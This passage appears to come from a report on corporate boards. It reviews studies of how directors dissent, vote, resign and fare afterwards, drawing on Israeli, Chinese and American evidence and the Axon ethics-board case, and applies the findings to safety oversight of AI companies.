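The boards almost always approved what management proposed. They rejected a proposal outright in 0.9 percent of decisions and partly in another 1.5 percent, or about one in forty combined. On average, 3.3 percent of a company's board votes were not unanimous. Opposition was rarest on business issues, where the boards wholly or partly rejected 1 percent of proposals, compared with 4.5 percent on personnel and benefits.

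Directors took milder steps much more often than they voted against proposals. They asked for further information or an update on 8 percent of the issues they discussed, with rates ranging from 1 percent at one company to 21 percent at another. They took some initiative of their own on 8.1 percent of issues, from small amendments to entirely new policies. In 63 percent of meetings, directors did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal.

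One director could sometimes start the process. At one company, management asked the board to approve its policy on which employees received cars. A director urged colleagues to look at it properly, and the board spent two meetings comparing the policy with those of other companies before writing a new one, which the company adopted. A count of dissenting votes would not include this episode. The stakes were low, though, and the example doesn't show that a lone director could do the same to a chief executive's favourite project.

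The minutes also show how much a chief executive can decide before a board votes. Management offered the board more than one option in only about 1 percent of decisions. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new partner and then told the board. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. An AI company could handle a model release much the same way.

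Management's control of information also mattered. At another company, operating results became so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. After many months, the directors agreed among themselves that the company needed a new chief executive, and some of them said so to the incumbent, who found a job elsewhere and was publicly thanked by the company. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive that year or were doing so. In at least two cases, the board had forced a departure that could have looked voluntary from outside.

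The sample is small and unusual. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expected directors with stronger financial incentives to be more active. They noted that earlier interview studies of large American companies had found the same reluctance to confront chief executives, so the pattern is less likely to be limited to Israeli state companies.

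They regard the low rates of dissent they found as consistent with Warther's model. But how these directors were appointed suggests that fear of ejection was not the whole explanation. The chief executive did not appoint them and could not sit on the board, and in practice their reappointment did not depend on their own performance or the company's. They still almost never voted no, which could reflect politeness, deference to someone who knew the business better, simple agreement, or changes that directors obtained before the vote.

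### What a unanimous vote can mean

Two budget disputes in the minutes show why votes are hard to interpret. At both companies, the directors thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too high. One board demanded a new budget with large cuts, which the minutes record as a decision against management. At the other company, the chief executive answered that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence. The directors backed down and approved the budget, so their vote looks like agreement.

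A board that approves management's proposal may still have examined it closely and influenced the decision. Two large companies asked their boards to approve costly early-retirement plans. One board accepted a single summary figure for the cost, with no explanation of what it included, and approved the plan almost at once. The other received detailed figures, asked which employees would qualify and what kinds of staff would replace them, and approved the plan at its next meeting, after getting answers.

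Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that disagreement was common in discussion before votes, and that directors in the minority often then voted with the majority. Some may have been afraid. Others may have got part of what they wanted, or seen no use in protesting once the argument was over.

*Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards* (Malenko, 2014) gives a reason to expect good discussion before some unanimous votes. In its model, explaining one's view to colleagues takes effort, and directors dislike voting differently from the rest. That dislike makes them try harder to persuade each other before the vote, because a director who fails must either vote alone or abandon their view. Stronger pressure to conform can therefore improve the discussion, even though it makes the votes less informative.

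Malenko's conclusion seems to conflict with Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's, in which the fear of losing can also silence directors during the discussion. The conclusions differ largely because directors fear different things in each. Directors who fear standing alone at the vote have strong reason to argue beforehand, while those whose chief executive punishes critical remarks have reason to stay quiet throughout. The chief executives of the Israeli companies attended virtually every board and committee meeting, and directors disagreed openly in front of them, which suggests that criticism in discussion was tolerated there. It may be tolerated less under a founder who can replace the board.

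The rarity of formal opposition also makes a short record uninformative. If a board opposed management on one decision in forty on average, and its decisions were independent, it would have about a 60 percent chance of going twenty decisions without opposing management. A young AI company's board could easily have no record of opposition and be no more timid than the boards in the Israeli study.

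Better evidence would come from what happened before the vote. If a board has influence, management would probably have to answer directors' questions, change some proposals, postpone some decisions and withdraw other proposals after directors object. These events would probably be rare with a frightened board, or its directors would repeatedly drop their objections as soon as the chief executive resisted. For an AI model, the most useful comparison would be between the release plan executives first brought to the board and the one they carried out.

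## What happens to directors who vote against management

Warther and later economists built models in which a director who opposes the chief executive and loses may also lose the seat. Records from China support that assumption, but more weakly than the economists expected. Independent directors there who voted against management were reappointed less often than colleagues who did not, but nearly half were still reappointed. It is unclear how much of the difference the votes caused, because many directors objected when they were about to leave anyway.

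### Why the evidence comes from China

China introduced independent directors in the 1990s, and a series of financial scandals soon damaged their reputation. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2018) reports that critics called the independent director a "flower vase", decorative and of little use. In 2001, the China Securities Regulatory Commission, which oversees the stock market, told listed companies to give at least a third of their board seats to independent directors. It also required those directors to publish opinions on matters that could hurt small shareholders, such as executive appointments, pay and large loans to affiliated companies.

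Since 2004, Chinese companies have also had to name any independent director who abstains or votes against a proposal, and report what the proposal was about and what the director thought of it. The Commission wanted early warning of trouble. Many of these companies have a dominant shareholder, often the state, who can profit at the expense of other shareholders, for instance by having the company guarantee another business's loans.

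In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) manually collected votes against management from the 2004 to 2012 annual reports of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They counted abstentions as dissent because a proposal in China needs a majority of votes in favour to pass. The typical board in their sample had nine members, three of them independent. Independent directors in China can serve at most two three-year terms at any one company.

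### How rare dissent was, and what followed it

Jiang and colleagues found 859 proposals on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. They estimate that such dissents occurred at about 0.6 percent of board meetings. The average company held 7.4 meetings a year, so at that rate it would go more than twenty years between dissents. Over the nine years of the study, 5.9 percent of independent directors dissented at least once, most of them only once.

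About two thirds of the disputed proposals drew dissent from only one independent director, whereas Warther's model predicts that several will usually dissent together. Many of the Chinese dissenters apparently acted without expecting support, or had reasons to object even if they were sure to lose.

Despite the independent directors' dissent, 92 percent of the disputed proposals passed. Three independent directors on a board of nine cannot block a proposal by themselves. About 30 percent of the disputes were over investments, mergers and restructuring; 16 percent were over deals with related parties; and 14 percent were over accounting and disclosure.

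The votes had more effect outside the boardroom. Daily news coverage of the company and the disputed issue rose to more than eight times its normal level, and share prices fell by 2.0 to 2.6 percent on average over the 21 days around the announcement. New bank lending to these companies also fell relative to lending to similar companies. Dissent almost always led the Commission to investigate. In June 2004, three independent directors of Ha Ci voted against deals with its controlling shareholders. The Commission opened an investigation at once, citing their dissent, and later penalised the company and its chair.

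Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that directors may sometimes dissent because they expect an investigation, so the votes did not necessarily cause the official penalties that followed. Even so, a director who lost the vote could usually count on an outside authority to investigate.

A 2011 study by Ye and colleagues found that companies later improved on most of the proposals that independent directors had refused to approve, according to *Network Centrality and Dissent Voting by Directors on Boards* (Zhang, Liu and Zhong, 2024). For example, after directors objected to a deal with a related party, the company did less business with related parties the next year.

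### Which directors vote no

Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal, using the 721 proposals on which at least one independent director dissented and at least one voted in favour. Since these directors faced the same proposal at the same company, the differences between their votes must come from differences between the directors. Comparing dissenters with directors at other companies would be misleading, because directors of a badly run company have more to object to.

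The results are given as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Independent directors dissented on these proposals 34.1 percent of the time, or odds of about 0.52. Being in a first term multiplied those odds by 0.79, to 0.41, or a 29 percent chance. So first-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than similar colleagues in their second and last term.

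| Characteristic of the director | Odds of dissenting are multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Ten years older than a colleague | 0.88 |
| In a first term, not a second | 0.79 |
| Has a social tie to the chair, chief executive or owner | 0.70 |
| Former government official | 0.53 |
| Chair or chief executive of another company | 0.34 |
| Lawyer | 1.8 |
| Accountant | 2.3 |

The figures for occupations are relative to a mixed group that includes consultants, engineers and retired people. Directors with more neutral or favourable press coverage dissented more, and so did those with more board seats. Age mattered mainly among directors who already had a reputation or several seats.

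Jiang and colleagues explain this pattern by the two audiences a director's career depends on. Management has a large say in whether the director gets another term, while other companies, investors and regulators notice whether the director is diligent. A first-term director has more reason to please management. In the last term that reason is gone, so the director risks less by speaking up and being outvoted. An early draft of the study, covering 2004 to 2009, reported the same result for last-term directors, so the finding does not depend on the later years.

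The first-term effect disappeared when the researchers also included boards that had no dissent. Their explanation is that managers are less likely to propose something dubious when they expect the directors to fight it. If so, directors who are willing to vote no have some influence that doesn't show up in a count of dissenting votes.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison to test whether directors' connections affect dissent. They mapped the network of people who sat on Chinese boards together, which grew from 13,415 directors in 2006 to 22,369 in 2013, and ranked each person by how central they were. They then looked at 1,785 disputed proposals at 454 companies, counting dissent by all directors, not only independent ones. Better-connected directors were more likely to dissent than colleagues voting on the same proposal. Zhang and colleagues think these directors learn more from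 their other boards and have a more visible reputation to protect.

The effect was weaker for independent directors. In China, most of them are former officials or academics. They may find it harder to use what they hear about business, and they depend on powerful insiders for future board seats. The study was published in 2024, but its voting data end in 2013, so it does not show whether directors still behave this way.

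Directors who dissent differ from those who do not, and this can distort comparisons between them, which is called a selection effect. In Zhang and colleagues' raw data, well-connected directors appeared to dissent less than others. Zhang and colleagues think this is because well-connected directors can choose better-run companies, where there is less to oppose. When they compared directors facing the same proposal, the well-connected ones dissented more.

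### Whether dissenters keep their seats

Jiang and colleagues write in their abstract that dissent is "eventually rewarded in the marketplace", which refers to seats at other companies. Dissenters did worse than their fellow directors at keeping their seats at the company where they had dissented.

Du and colleagues found the same result with different data. Of the 10,142 published opinions they studied from 2005 to 2010, 138 contained an objection, a reservation or an abstention.

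| Outcome | Study | Directors who objected | Directors who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won another term on the same board | Jiang and colleagues | 44.6% | 55.6% |
| Left the same board before the term ended | Jiang and colleagues | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Still on the same board two years later | Du and colleagues | 45.7% | 58.4% |
| New seats gained within two years | Du and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.158 |

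Dissenters were about 11 percentage points less likely than their colleagues to win another term. That difference is substantial, but many directors in both groups left. After Du and colleagues adjusted for differences between companies and directors, dissenters still had about half the odds of keeping their seats. The gap was smaller and less certain when they compared dissenters only with other directors at companies where someone had dissented.

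According to Jiang and colleagues, dissent roughly doubled a director's odds of leaving before the end of the term, although that estimate comes from only 53 boards and is imprecise. The odds more than tripled for directors who held no other board seat, but did not clearly increase for those with several seats or with press coverage. Prominent directors may be harder to push out, or more willing to stay after a quarrel.

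Objections also became much rarer. Of the 138 in Du and colleagues' sample, 115 came in 2005 and 2006, and only two in each of 2008 and 2009. Directors may have learned that objecting could hurt them. A more encouraging possibility is that companies learned to settle disputes before directors had to publish an opinion.

### Dissent on the way out

The timing of dissent affects how to read the figures on lost seats. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna's *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), which also used Chinese data, found that independent directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who appointed them had left. They were also more likely to dissent in the 60 days before either they or the chair left the board.

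In their 2013 working paper, Ma and Khanna reported that the final 4 percent of an average director's tenure contained 27 percent of the dissent. Directors objected at about nine times the rate in this period as in the rest of their time on the board. They tended to give mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticized management openly.

Ma and Khanna explain this as a breakdown of reciprocity. A director feels indebted to the chair who offered the seat and supports the chair in return, until one of the two leaves. This situation is common. Zhang and colleagues cite Ma and Khanna's finding that in 55.5 percent of cases, counting each company once a year, the current chair had appointed every independent director on the board.

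If many directors object only when they are already leaving, their departures are not punishment for objecting, and the gaps in the table overstate the effect of dissent. Jiang and colleagues tested whether dissenters were giving up board work in general by looking at those who sat on several boards. They were not, since they lost an average of 0.40 seats at their other companies, while fellow directors there lost 0.42. The test can't rule out that a director had fallen out with one company and decided to leave it before casting the dissenting vote.

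The figures are also biased in the opposite direction. Directors who expected severe punishment probably kept quiet, so those who voted no may have had the least to lose. An ordinary first-term director might have fared worse after voting no than the actual dissenters did. The figures therefore don't give a reliable estimate of how much dissent would harm a director picked at random.

A director in a safety seat who objects two months before the end of a term can put a warning on record but has little time to see whether management acts on it.

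### Seats at other companies

Findings conflict on whether other boards reward dissenters. Jiang and colleagues found that, over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats elsewhere than other directors on the same board, or about 9 percent of the 1.7 seats an average director held. The gain went mainly to directors with no press coverage or no other seat, who were also most at risk of leaving early. Their public dissent may have been the first thing other companies learned about them.

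Du and colleagues found that objectors gained fewer new seats than other directors (see table). Objectors were no more likely to lose their existing seats at other companies, except perhaps where a controlling shareholder had a strong hold on the company. Ma and Khanna reported in 2013 that dissenters were significantly more likely to leave the market for directors, at an estimated cost of more than 10 percent of annual income. That result deserves less weight because the summary of the published article no longer includes it.

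The studies disagree partly because they compared dissenters with different groups. Jiang and colleagues compared a dissenter with others on the same board, while Du and colleagues, when counting new seats, compared objectors with directors across the whole market. Suppose that directors of a troubled company gain 0.10 fewer seats than directors elsewhere, but the one who objected has only half that shortfall. The objector would gain 0.05 more seats than the rest of the board and 0.05 fewer than directors elsewhere, so the first comparison would correctly show a reward and the second a penalty.

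The studies also followed partly different directors. In a 2014 draft, Jiang and colleagues noted that 65 percent of the dissents in their sample had no published opinion. Their comparison of directors within the same board better shows how the vote itself affected a career. The comparison by Du and colleagues is closer to what a director can expect after ending up on a board where there is something to object to.

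In a summary of their research, Khanna and Ma (2013) described the dilemma that dissent creates for independent directors in China. A dissenting vote helps their public reputation for active monitoring but harms their private reputation for being friendly to controlling shareholders and top managers, and they need both.

Even on the favourable figures, boards lose some of the critics they need, and the seats those directors gain at other companies don't make up for that. A hundred dissenters would lose about eleven reappointments and gain about fifteen extra seats elsewhere. These numbers come from different comparisons, so the net figure is only rough, but it suggests that many dissenters gained about as much as they lost in their careers.

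### Protection from official penalties

Chinese directors also had a legal reason to object. Under the country's company law, a director whose objection is recorded in the minutes may escape liability if the board's decision turns out to be illegal. Du and colleagues describe the case of Xinjiang Tunhe, which published a false annual report for 2003. The Commission punished the directors and top executives, except for one independent director who had objected at board meetings in April 2004.

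According to Jiang and colleagues, about 44 percent of independent directors at companies that the authorities penalised also received a personal penalty. Directors who dissented had a lower risk, about 31 percent, all else equal, though the evidence for this difference is fairly weak. Among the only 90 directors whose work histories the researchers could trace, the chance of a demotion rose from negligible to almost 10 percent after a penalty.

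The dissenter's colleagues shared much of the protection, because the authorities tended to treat all the independent directors on a board alike if any of them had objected. A director could therefore stay silent and hope that someone else would object, the same temptation that keeps directors quiet in Warther's model.

### Directors who dismiss a chief executive

Voting to dismiss the chief executive challenges management more than opposing a single proposal does, and it can succeed. Jiang and colleagues cite several studies, including Farrell and Whidbee's *The consequences of forced CEO succession for outside directors* (2000), that link directors' later careers to how well they did the job, and give dismissing an underperforming chief executive as an example of doing it well. Westphal and Khanna, by contrast, found that directors who had strengthened boards against management were shunned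 on their other boards. These findings could both be true if some companies want demanding directors but many of their fellow directors do not.

The reward for dismissing a chief executive may depend on whether the executive performed badly by ordinary business standards. Investors who have lost money have reason to welcome the dismissal, and other companies can see why the board acted. A board that dismisses a commercially successful chief executive over safety or honesty cannot count on investors' approval or other companies' understanding.

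A director who objects may not stay on the board even if the chief executive or chair leaves. In Du and colleagues' sample, the chief executive or chair left within two years in 54 percent of the cases where a director had objected, compared with 34 percent of the others. Poor results may explain much of that difference, because companies that drew objections were less profitable. Independent directors were also more likely to leave when the chief executive or chair did.

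Zhang and colleagues report that boards reject proposals more often in South Korea than in China. They cite a 2022 study by Kang, Kim and Oh, who found that South Korean companies whose boards had rejected a proposal were more likely to replace a poorly performing chief executive in the following years. This evidence concerns ordinary business failure, not AI safety.

### How far the findings apply to AI companies

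The risk of losing the seat probably carries over best to other countries and industries, because it requires only that someone with influence over appointments dislikes dissent. The risk is likely greatest under a controlling shareholder, as at Meta. In China, independent directors dissented less at companies where the largest shareholder owned more of the stock, perhaps because such shareholders chose quieter directors.

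The rewards are less likely to carry over to dissent on AI safety. Chinese dissenters were often defending outside shareholders against insiders, so investors and banks had a financial reason to value the warning. A director who opposes releasing a profitable AI model may be asking shareholders to give up money, and another company looking for someone to protect its investors could therefore choose a different candidate.

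Safety objections are also harder to prove right afterwards than objections to false accounts. An investigator can later establish that accounts were false, but if a director persuades the board to delay a model and nothing goes wrong, outsiders cannot tell whether the delay prevented harm or was unnecessary.

The Chinese regulator did much to make dissent effective, and American directors have no equivalent. US companies don't disclose how directors vote, so a dissenting vote cannot alert a regulator as it does in China. Jiang and colleagues add that American directors face legal risk mainly from shareholder lawsuits, and that the securities regulator rarely pursues outside directors. American directors therefore have less reason to put an objection on record as protection against official penalties.

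The market for directors is also much smaller in AI, because only a few companies develop the most advanced models. By 2012, China had 2,494 listed companies, all of which needed independent directors, so someone who lost one seat could look for another on many other boards. But a safety researcher with a secure post at a university or research institute may not need another board seat. Such a person would resemble the better-known Chinese directors, who dissented more and showed no clear increase in early departures.

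Because of term limits, Chinese independent directors who won a second term had a period when they did not have to worry about reappointment, while directors who can serve indefinitely always risk losing their next term. The Chinese results suggest that a single long, non-renewable term would make dissent easier, although none of these studies tested this.

Selection effects also limit the comparison. Jiang and colleagues' best estimates cover only proposals that split the independent directors, a tiny share of all board business. Management or large shareholders had usually nominated these directors. A company that appoints a known safety advocate may get someone more willing to object than any of them, while a company that wants to avoid dissent can choose someone less willing, so the average Chinese director is a poor guide to either appointee.

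The 92 percent pass rate for disputed proposals should not carry over directly either, because it partly reflects independent directors holding only about a third of the seats. Where they hold most of the votes, or control a committee that can stop a release, one director who changes a colleague's mind may change the result.

Khanna and Ma suspected that China's disclosure rule reduces dissent, because a board that must publish a dissenting vote will work harder to settle the dispute first. If they are right, boards that can keep their votes secret may see more dissent than the Chinese figures suggest. But the public would not learn of it, so it would lack the outside pressure that made dissent matter in China.

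## What directors achieve by resigning in protest

Most of the Chinese directors who voted against management finished their terms, but a director who resigns in protest immediately loses the seat, the vote and access to board papers. The director can then tell outsiders that something is wrong, but this is worth giving up the seat only if someone outside hears the reason and can act on it.

### Exit and voice

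The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). A director who asks awkward questions or votes no is using voice, while one who resigns without explanation is using exit. A protest resignation combines the two, but a director can use it only once.

Hirschman argued that a believable threat to leave can make others listen. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses its best critics. He also pointed out that nobody can fully escape a public harm by leaving. For example, a director who resigns from an AI company over a dangerous model is still exposed to the model.

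How much a director loses by resigning depends on how the board is divided. Suppose four directors on a board of nine want to halt a release, so they need one more vote. If one of the four resigns in protest, the other three need two more, because a majority of the remaining eight is five. They still need two if the board fills the seat with someone who favours the release. A director outnumbered eight to one gives up a vote that was unlikely to change the outcome, but also loses the opportunity to question executives and persuade colleagues.

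The law firm Perkins Coie (2024) advises directors who disagree with a company's strategy to keep considering whether they are still an effective voice or have become constant dissenters who no longer serve shareholders. It recommends that those who leave do so clearly and amicably. A director with a safety objection may find it hard to do both, because stating the objection in a resignation letter usually makes the letter less friendly.

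### What a US company must report

American public companies must report a director's resignation within four business days under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. According to *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Eckstein and Granov, 2024), if the director left because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must briefly describe the circumstances and list the board committees on which the director sat. It must also give the director a copy of the filing. The director can reply with a letter saying where the account is wrong, which the company must file publicly within two business days.

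Before August 2004, a company had to disclose the nature of a disagreement only if the departing director asked it to. The stricter rule that took effect then seems to have brought more disputes into the open. *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) cites a sample of 168 director resignations from 1995 to 2006, collected by Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen. More than 42 percent of them came from the last two years of that period. The accounting scandals of the early 2000s may also have made directors more willing to quarrel.

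The rule still lets companies and directors say little about a resignation. The company writes the first account, and the director doesn't have to respond to it. If there was no disagreement of the specified kind, the company only has to report the departure and its date. A director who wants to avoid a fight can cite other commitments, and the company has no reason to question that.

Private companies are exempt from the rule, so OpenAI did not have to file anything when three directors left its board in November 2023. Anthropic will have to comply once its planned share offering goes ahead.

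### Tom Perkins and Hewlett-Packard

The best-known test of the rule began in May 2006 at Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker. The company's chair, Patricia Dunn, had ordered an investigation into who was leaking board discussions to journalists. Investigators obtained the phone records of directors and reporters by impersonating them, a practice called pretexting. When Dunn told the board which director they had identified, Tom Perkins, a venture capitalist on the board, objected to how she had handled the matter and resigned during the meeting.

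Hewlett-Packard reported the resignation four days later and gave no reason, because it had concluded, with legal advice, that Perkins's disagreement was with the chair and not with the company's operations, policies or practices. Perkins disputed the company's account over the summer and took the matter to the authorities. In September, Hewlett-Packard disclosed why he had left and that its investigators had used pretexting. Congress held hearings, Dunn left the board, and the company paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case brought by California's attorney general.

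In May 2007, a year after the resignation, the SEC found that Hewlett-Packard should have disclosed the disagreement in its original filing. The company settled without admitting or denying the finding. The SEC ordered it not to break the rule again, but did not fine it.

Perkins's resignation eventually informed the public, but only because he kept pressing after he left. He was rich and well known, he had a specific complaint that investigators could check, and the conduct he complained of was possibly criminal. A safety researcher who resigned because a model's test results looked worrying might have none of these advantages. There might be no crime, and the evidence would probably be confidential.

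### How often directors give a disagreement as the reason

Eckstein and Granov searched 54,404 Form 8-K filings made by S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024 and found 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives. Companies attributed only four of them, about one in a thousand, to a disagreement. Eckstein and Granov add that the public had often heard of the conflict before the company filed, so investors learned little even from these four filings.

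Some of the filings that mention no disagreement must reflect ordinary retirements and job changes, but companies also leave out disagreements that matter. When the investor Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company's filing mentioned no disagreement. Journalists later reported that he was frustrated with Meta's attention to the metaverse, its virtual-reality project, and had raised this at a board meeting before he left.

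Open disputes seem to be more common at smaller companies. A later version of Agrawal and Chen's study covered 181 resignations amid disputes at 80 small firms. The S&P 500 figure therefore probably understates how often directors of American companies resign in open protest, though it may be roughly right for the largest companies.

Companies risk little by omitting the required reason for a director's resignation. According to Eckstein and Granov, the SEC usually punishes such violations lightly or only as part of a larger disclosure case. A regulator can learn more by asking. When Amir Barnea resigned from the board of Israel's Bank Hapoalim after a year, Globes' *Controversy over Hapoalim external director's resignation* reported that he had just met a lawyer associated with the bank's controlling shareholder. The head of Israel's securities regulator demanded an explanation, and the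 bank's reply the next day showed that Barnea's resignation was closer to a removal than a voluntary departure. Globes' *Hapoalim admits Barnea was pressed to resign* reports the bank's defence that he did not hold the protected kind of seat from which a company cannot dismiss a director.

### What happens after a public resignation

Dewally and Peck studied resignations by outside directors that the American financial press reported between 1990 and 2003. After dropping companies with missing data, they had 52 announcements involving 69 directors. They compared these with 52 randomly chosen companies where an outside director had left without an announcement.

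In half of the announcements, directors said they were too busy or gave family or health reasons. Dewally and Peck classed the other half as conflicts, though only 12 of those 26 involved a complaint about uncooperative management. Three followed an investigation or a shareholder lawsuit, two cited poor company performance, and two came with a cut in the director's shareholding. In the remaining seven, the director gave no reason, but they counted as conflicts because investors reacted badly to them.

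| | Conflict | "Busy" | Quiet departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that had reported a loss | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Chief executive also chaired the board | 62% | 38% | 40% |
| Average share return over the next six months, relative to the market | +27.9% | −4.4% | −5.0% |
| Companies that changed their chief executive or other top managers in the following year | 58% | 33% | 4% |

Share prices fell by an average of 3.1 percent around the conflict announcements but did not clearly move around the "busy" ones. Dewally and Peck interpreted the later rise in share prices and the management changes as signs that public criticism had pushed the remaining directors to act.

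The evidence on share prices is weak. The six-month gain barely passes a lenient statistical test, and after twelve months it shrank to 3.6 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These shares had trailed the market by 40 percent in the year before, so some recovery was likely anyway. Seven of the conflict companies also left the stock exchange within six months, two of them after filing for bankruptcy. Dewally and Peck assumed that such companies matched the market in the months with no share price, which leaves any further losses out of the average.

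The difference in management changes is large, and it remained after Dewally and Peck controlled for other company characteristics. But they acknowledge that directors may have resigned because they expected the changes, or may have been blocking the changes until they left. Bad results may also explain many of the changes, since they had already given the remaining directors a reason to act when the resignations came.

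These directors seldom resigned alone. In the conflict cases, an average of 39 percent of a company's outside directors left at the same time, about twice the share in the other groups. Many worked in finance and sat on the audit committee, where a scandal over the accounts would have embarrassed them personally. Dewally and Peck concluded that such directors resign publicly mainly to protect their reputations, and that the pressure on management is a side effect.

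The most relevant finding for a director in a safety seat may be that the companies whose directors resigned in protest had weaker boards and falling profits, so shareholders already wanted change. A director who resigned over safety at a company with fast-growing sales would be asking the remaining directors to act against what most investors want.

### Leaving before the trouble starts

Directors who leave quietly may also know of problems at the company. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, studied 7,154 departures of independent directors from American companies between 1999 and 2010. They estimated how likely each director was to stay another year from the director's age, other jobs and attendance, and from the company's results. They counted a departure as a surprise if the director had been more than 75 percent likely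 to stay, and about 30 percent of departures qualified.

After a director left unexpectedly, companies were more likely to correct their accounts because of irregularities, face a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud, make an acquisition that investors disliked, or suffer an unusually sharp fall in share price. The chance of at least one of these within a year rose by about 3 percentage points, compared with an average of 19 percent, but it did not rise after expected departures.

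When a company runs into trouble after a good director leaves, the loss may have caused the trouble, or the director may have seen it coming and left. To test these explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 independent directors who had died. These directors also left unexpectedly, but not because of what they knew about the company. If losing a director caused the trouble, companies should have done worse after these deaths too. In general they did not, although the researchers could not rule out an effect on sharp falls in share price. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that directors leave because they expect trouble.

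Departing directors apparently had a warning to give, but most kept it to themselves, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that directors will speak up. Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined 361 departures with no other company news around the same date, and found only two surprise departures in which the director cited a disagreement. Share prices fell by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percent around the surprise departures. In the wider sample, the shares trailed the market for a year afterward, which suggests that investors had at first recognized only part of the problem.

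Even an attentive outsider could not learn much from one silent departure. If the risk of these events in the next year rises from 19 to 22 percent when a director leaves unexpectedly, 78 of every 100 companies with such a departure will still have none. The pattern is visible across thousands of departures, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues suggest structuring directors' pay so that quitting before bad news costs them money. That remedy would not suit Anthropic's trustees, who are supposed to have no financial stake in the company.

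### Whether the stated reasons are true

Directors who expect trouble have reasons to hide it. They may own shares, do business with the company, or want seats on other boards. In *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth...*, Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that directors were more likely to resign when the company was about to do badly and when they had more reputation to lose. They concluded that these directors hid their real reasons for leaving by giving harmless ones that nobody could check. Investors reacted negatively to the resignations, but not strongly enough.

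Two drafts of the study differ on whether a director's stated reason for resigning helps predict the company's later results. In one draft, vague, uncheckable or missing reasons were associated with poor results before and after the departure, so an outsider could treat vagueness as a warning. In the other, the type of reason did not predict later results, and lawsuits were more likely after resignations of every type. Under either draft, a director's claim to be busy should not reassure an outsider.

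Dewally and Peck were more inclined to believe directors who said they were leaving because they were busy. They found no sign that these directors were covering for management, since the companies had not inflated their earnings or overpaid their chief executives. The study's sample was much smaller, though, and included only directors whose departures had made the news.

### Careers and lawsuits

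Resigning in protest appears to hurt a director's career more than voting no. Eckstein and Granov cite a 2010 working paper by Cassandra Marshall, who studied 278 resignations after boardroom disputes and found that directors who resigned in protest lost a net 85 percent of their board seats over the next five years. By contrast, Jiang et al. found that Chinese directors who dissented gained slightly more seats elsewhere than their colleagues did.

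Eckstein and Granov infer that companies value a critic who speaks up inside the boardroom and avoid one who leaves in public. That may be right, but the two results come from different countries and from companies in different kinds of trouble. Directors also lose seats if they stay at a company that turns out to have committed fraud. A fairer test would compare directors who resigned in protest with those who stayed on the same board, as Jiang and colleagues did for votes.

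Resigning doesn't always end a director's legal exposure either. In a 2013 Delaware case about Puda Coal, independent directors discovered that the chair had taken most of the company's assets. They resigned, which left the chair as the only director. The judge refused to dismiss a claim that the directors had breached their duties by resigning. Later that year, in a case about the jewellery company Fuqi, another Delaware judge let a similar claim proceed, even though some of the directors had resigned in protest at management's handling of an investigation.

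Both rulings came at an early stage and involved extreme facts, and neither established that the directors were liable or when a resignation becomes a breach. But the reasoning is relevant to a safety dispute, where a director who believes that executives are about to do serious harm, and who leaves them in sole control, may have to explain why resigning was better than staying to fight.

### Axon's AI ethics board

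The nearest example involving AI comes from Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. In 2018, it set up an AI ethics board of outside experts to advise on new products. The following year, the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed.

In 2022, Axon consulted the board about a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and the members voted eight to four against it. Then, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected, and members had urged the company to hold back.

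Nine of the twelve members resigned within days. They objected to the armed drones, to the constant camera surveillance of schools that the system would require, and to the company's decision to go ahead without proper consultation. Axon paused the project as the resignations became public.

This is about as successful as a protest resignation gets, but the resignations were probably not the only cause. The ethics board and many others had already criticised the plan publicly, and the product was only an idea, so Axon lost little by pausing it. The company later created a new advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, a use the original board had advised against. Most of that board's members had left by then and could not try to prevent the test, though they might have failed anyway because technology and opinion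 had changed.

Resignation is also more attractive to advisers than to directors. Axon's advisers had no legal authority over the company, so by resigning they gave up only a chance to be heard. If nine of twelve directors had objected, they would not have needed to resign, because they could have voted to cancel the project and, if necessary, replaced the chief executive. Resigning would have left the other three in control.

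### When leaving informs anyone

Axon's advisers and Perkins gave specific reasons that outsiders could understand without seeing confidential documents, and they kept their former colleagues from supplying the only explanation. Both companies also faced outsiders who could hurt them, prosecutors and Congress in Perkins's case and police departments and the public in Axon's. The directors in the large studies mostly did none of this, and investors learned little from their departures.

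A director who resigns from a private AI company would have to arrange much of what the SEC's rule requires at public companies. The director would need to write down the disagreement before leaving, so that the company cannot later attribute it to personality or lack of time, and find someone with authority to receive that record. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware are obvious candidates because they negotiated the safety terms of its 2025 restructuring. A resignation letter that mentions only "differences over direction" would give them nothing to investigate.

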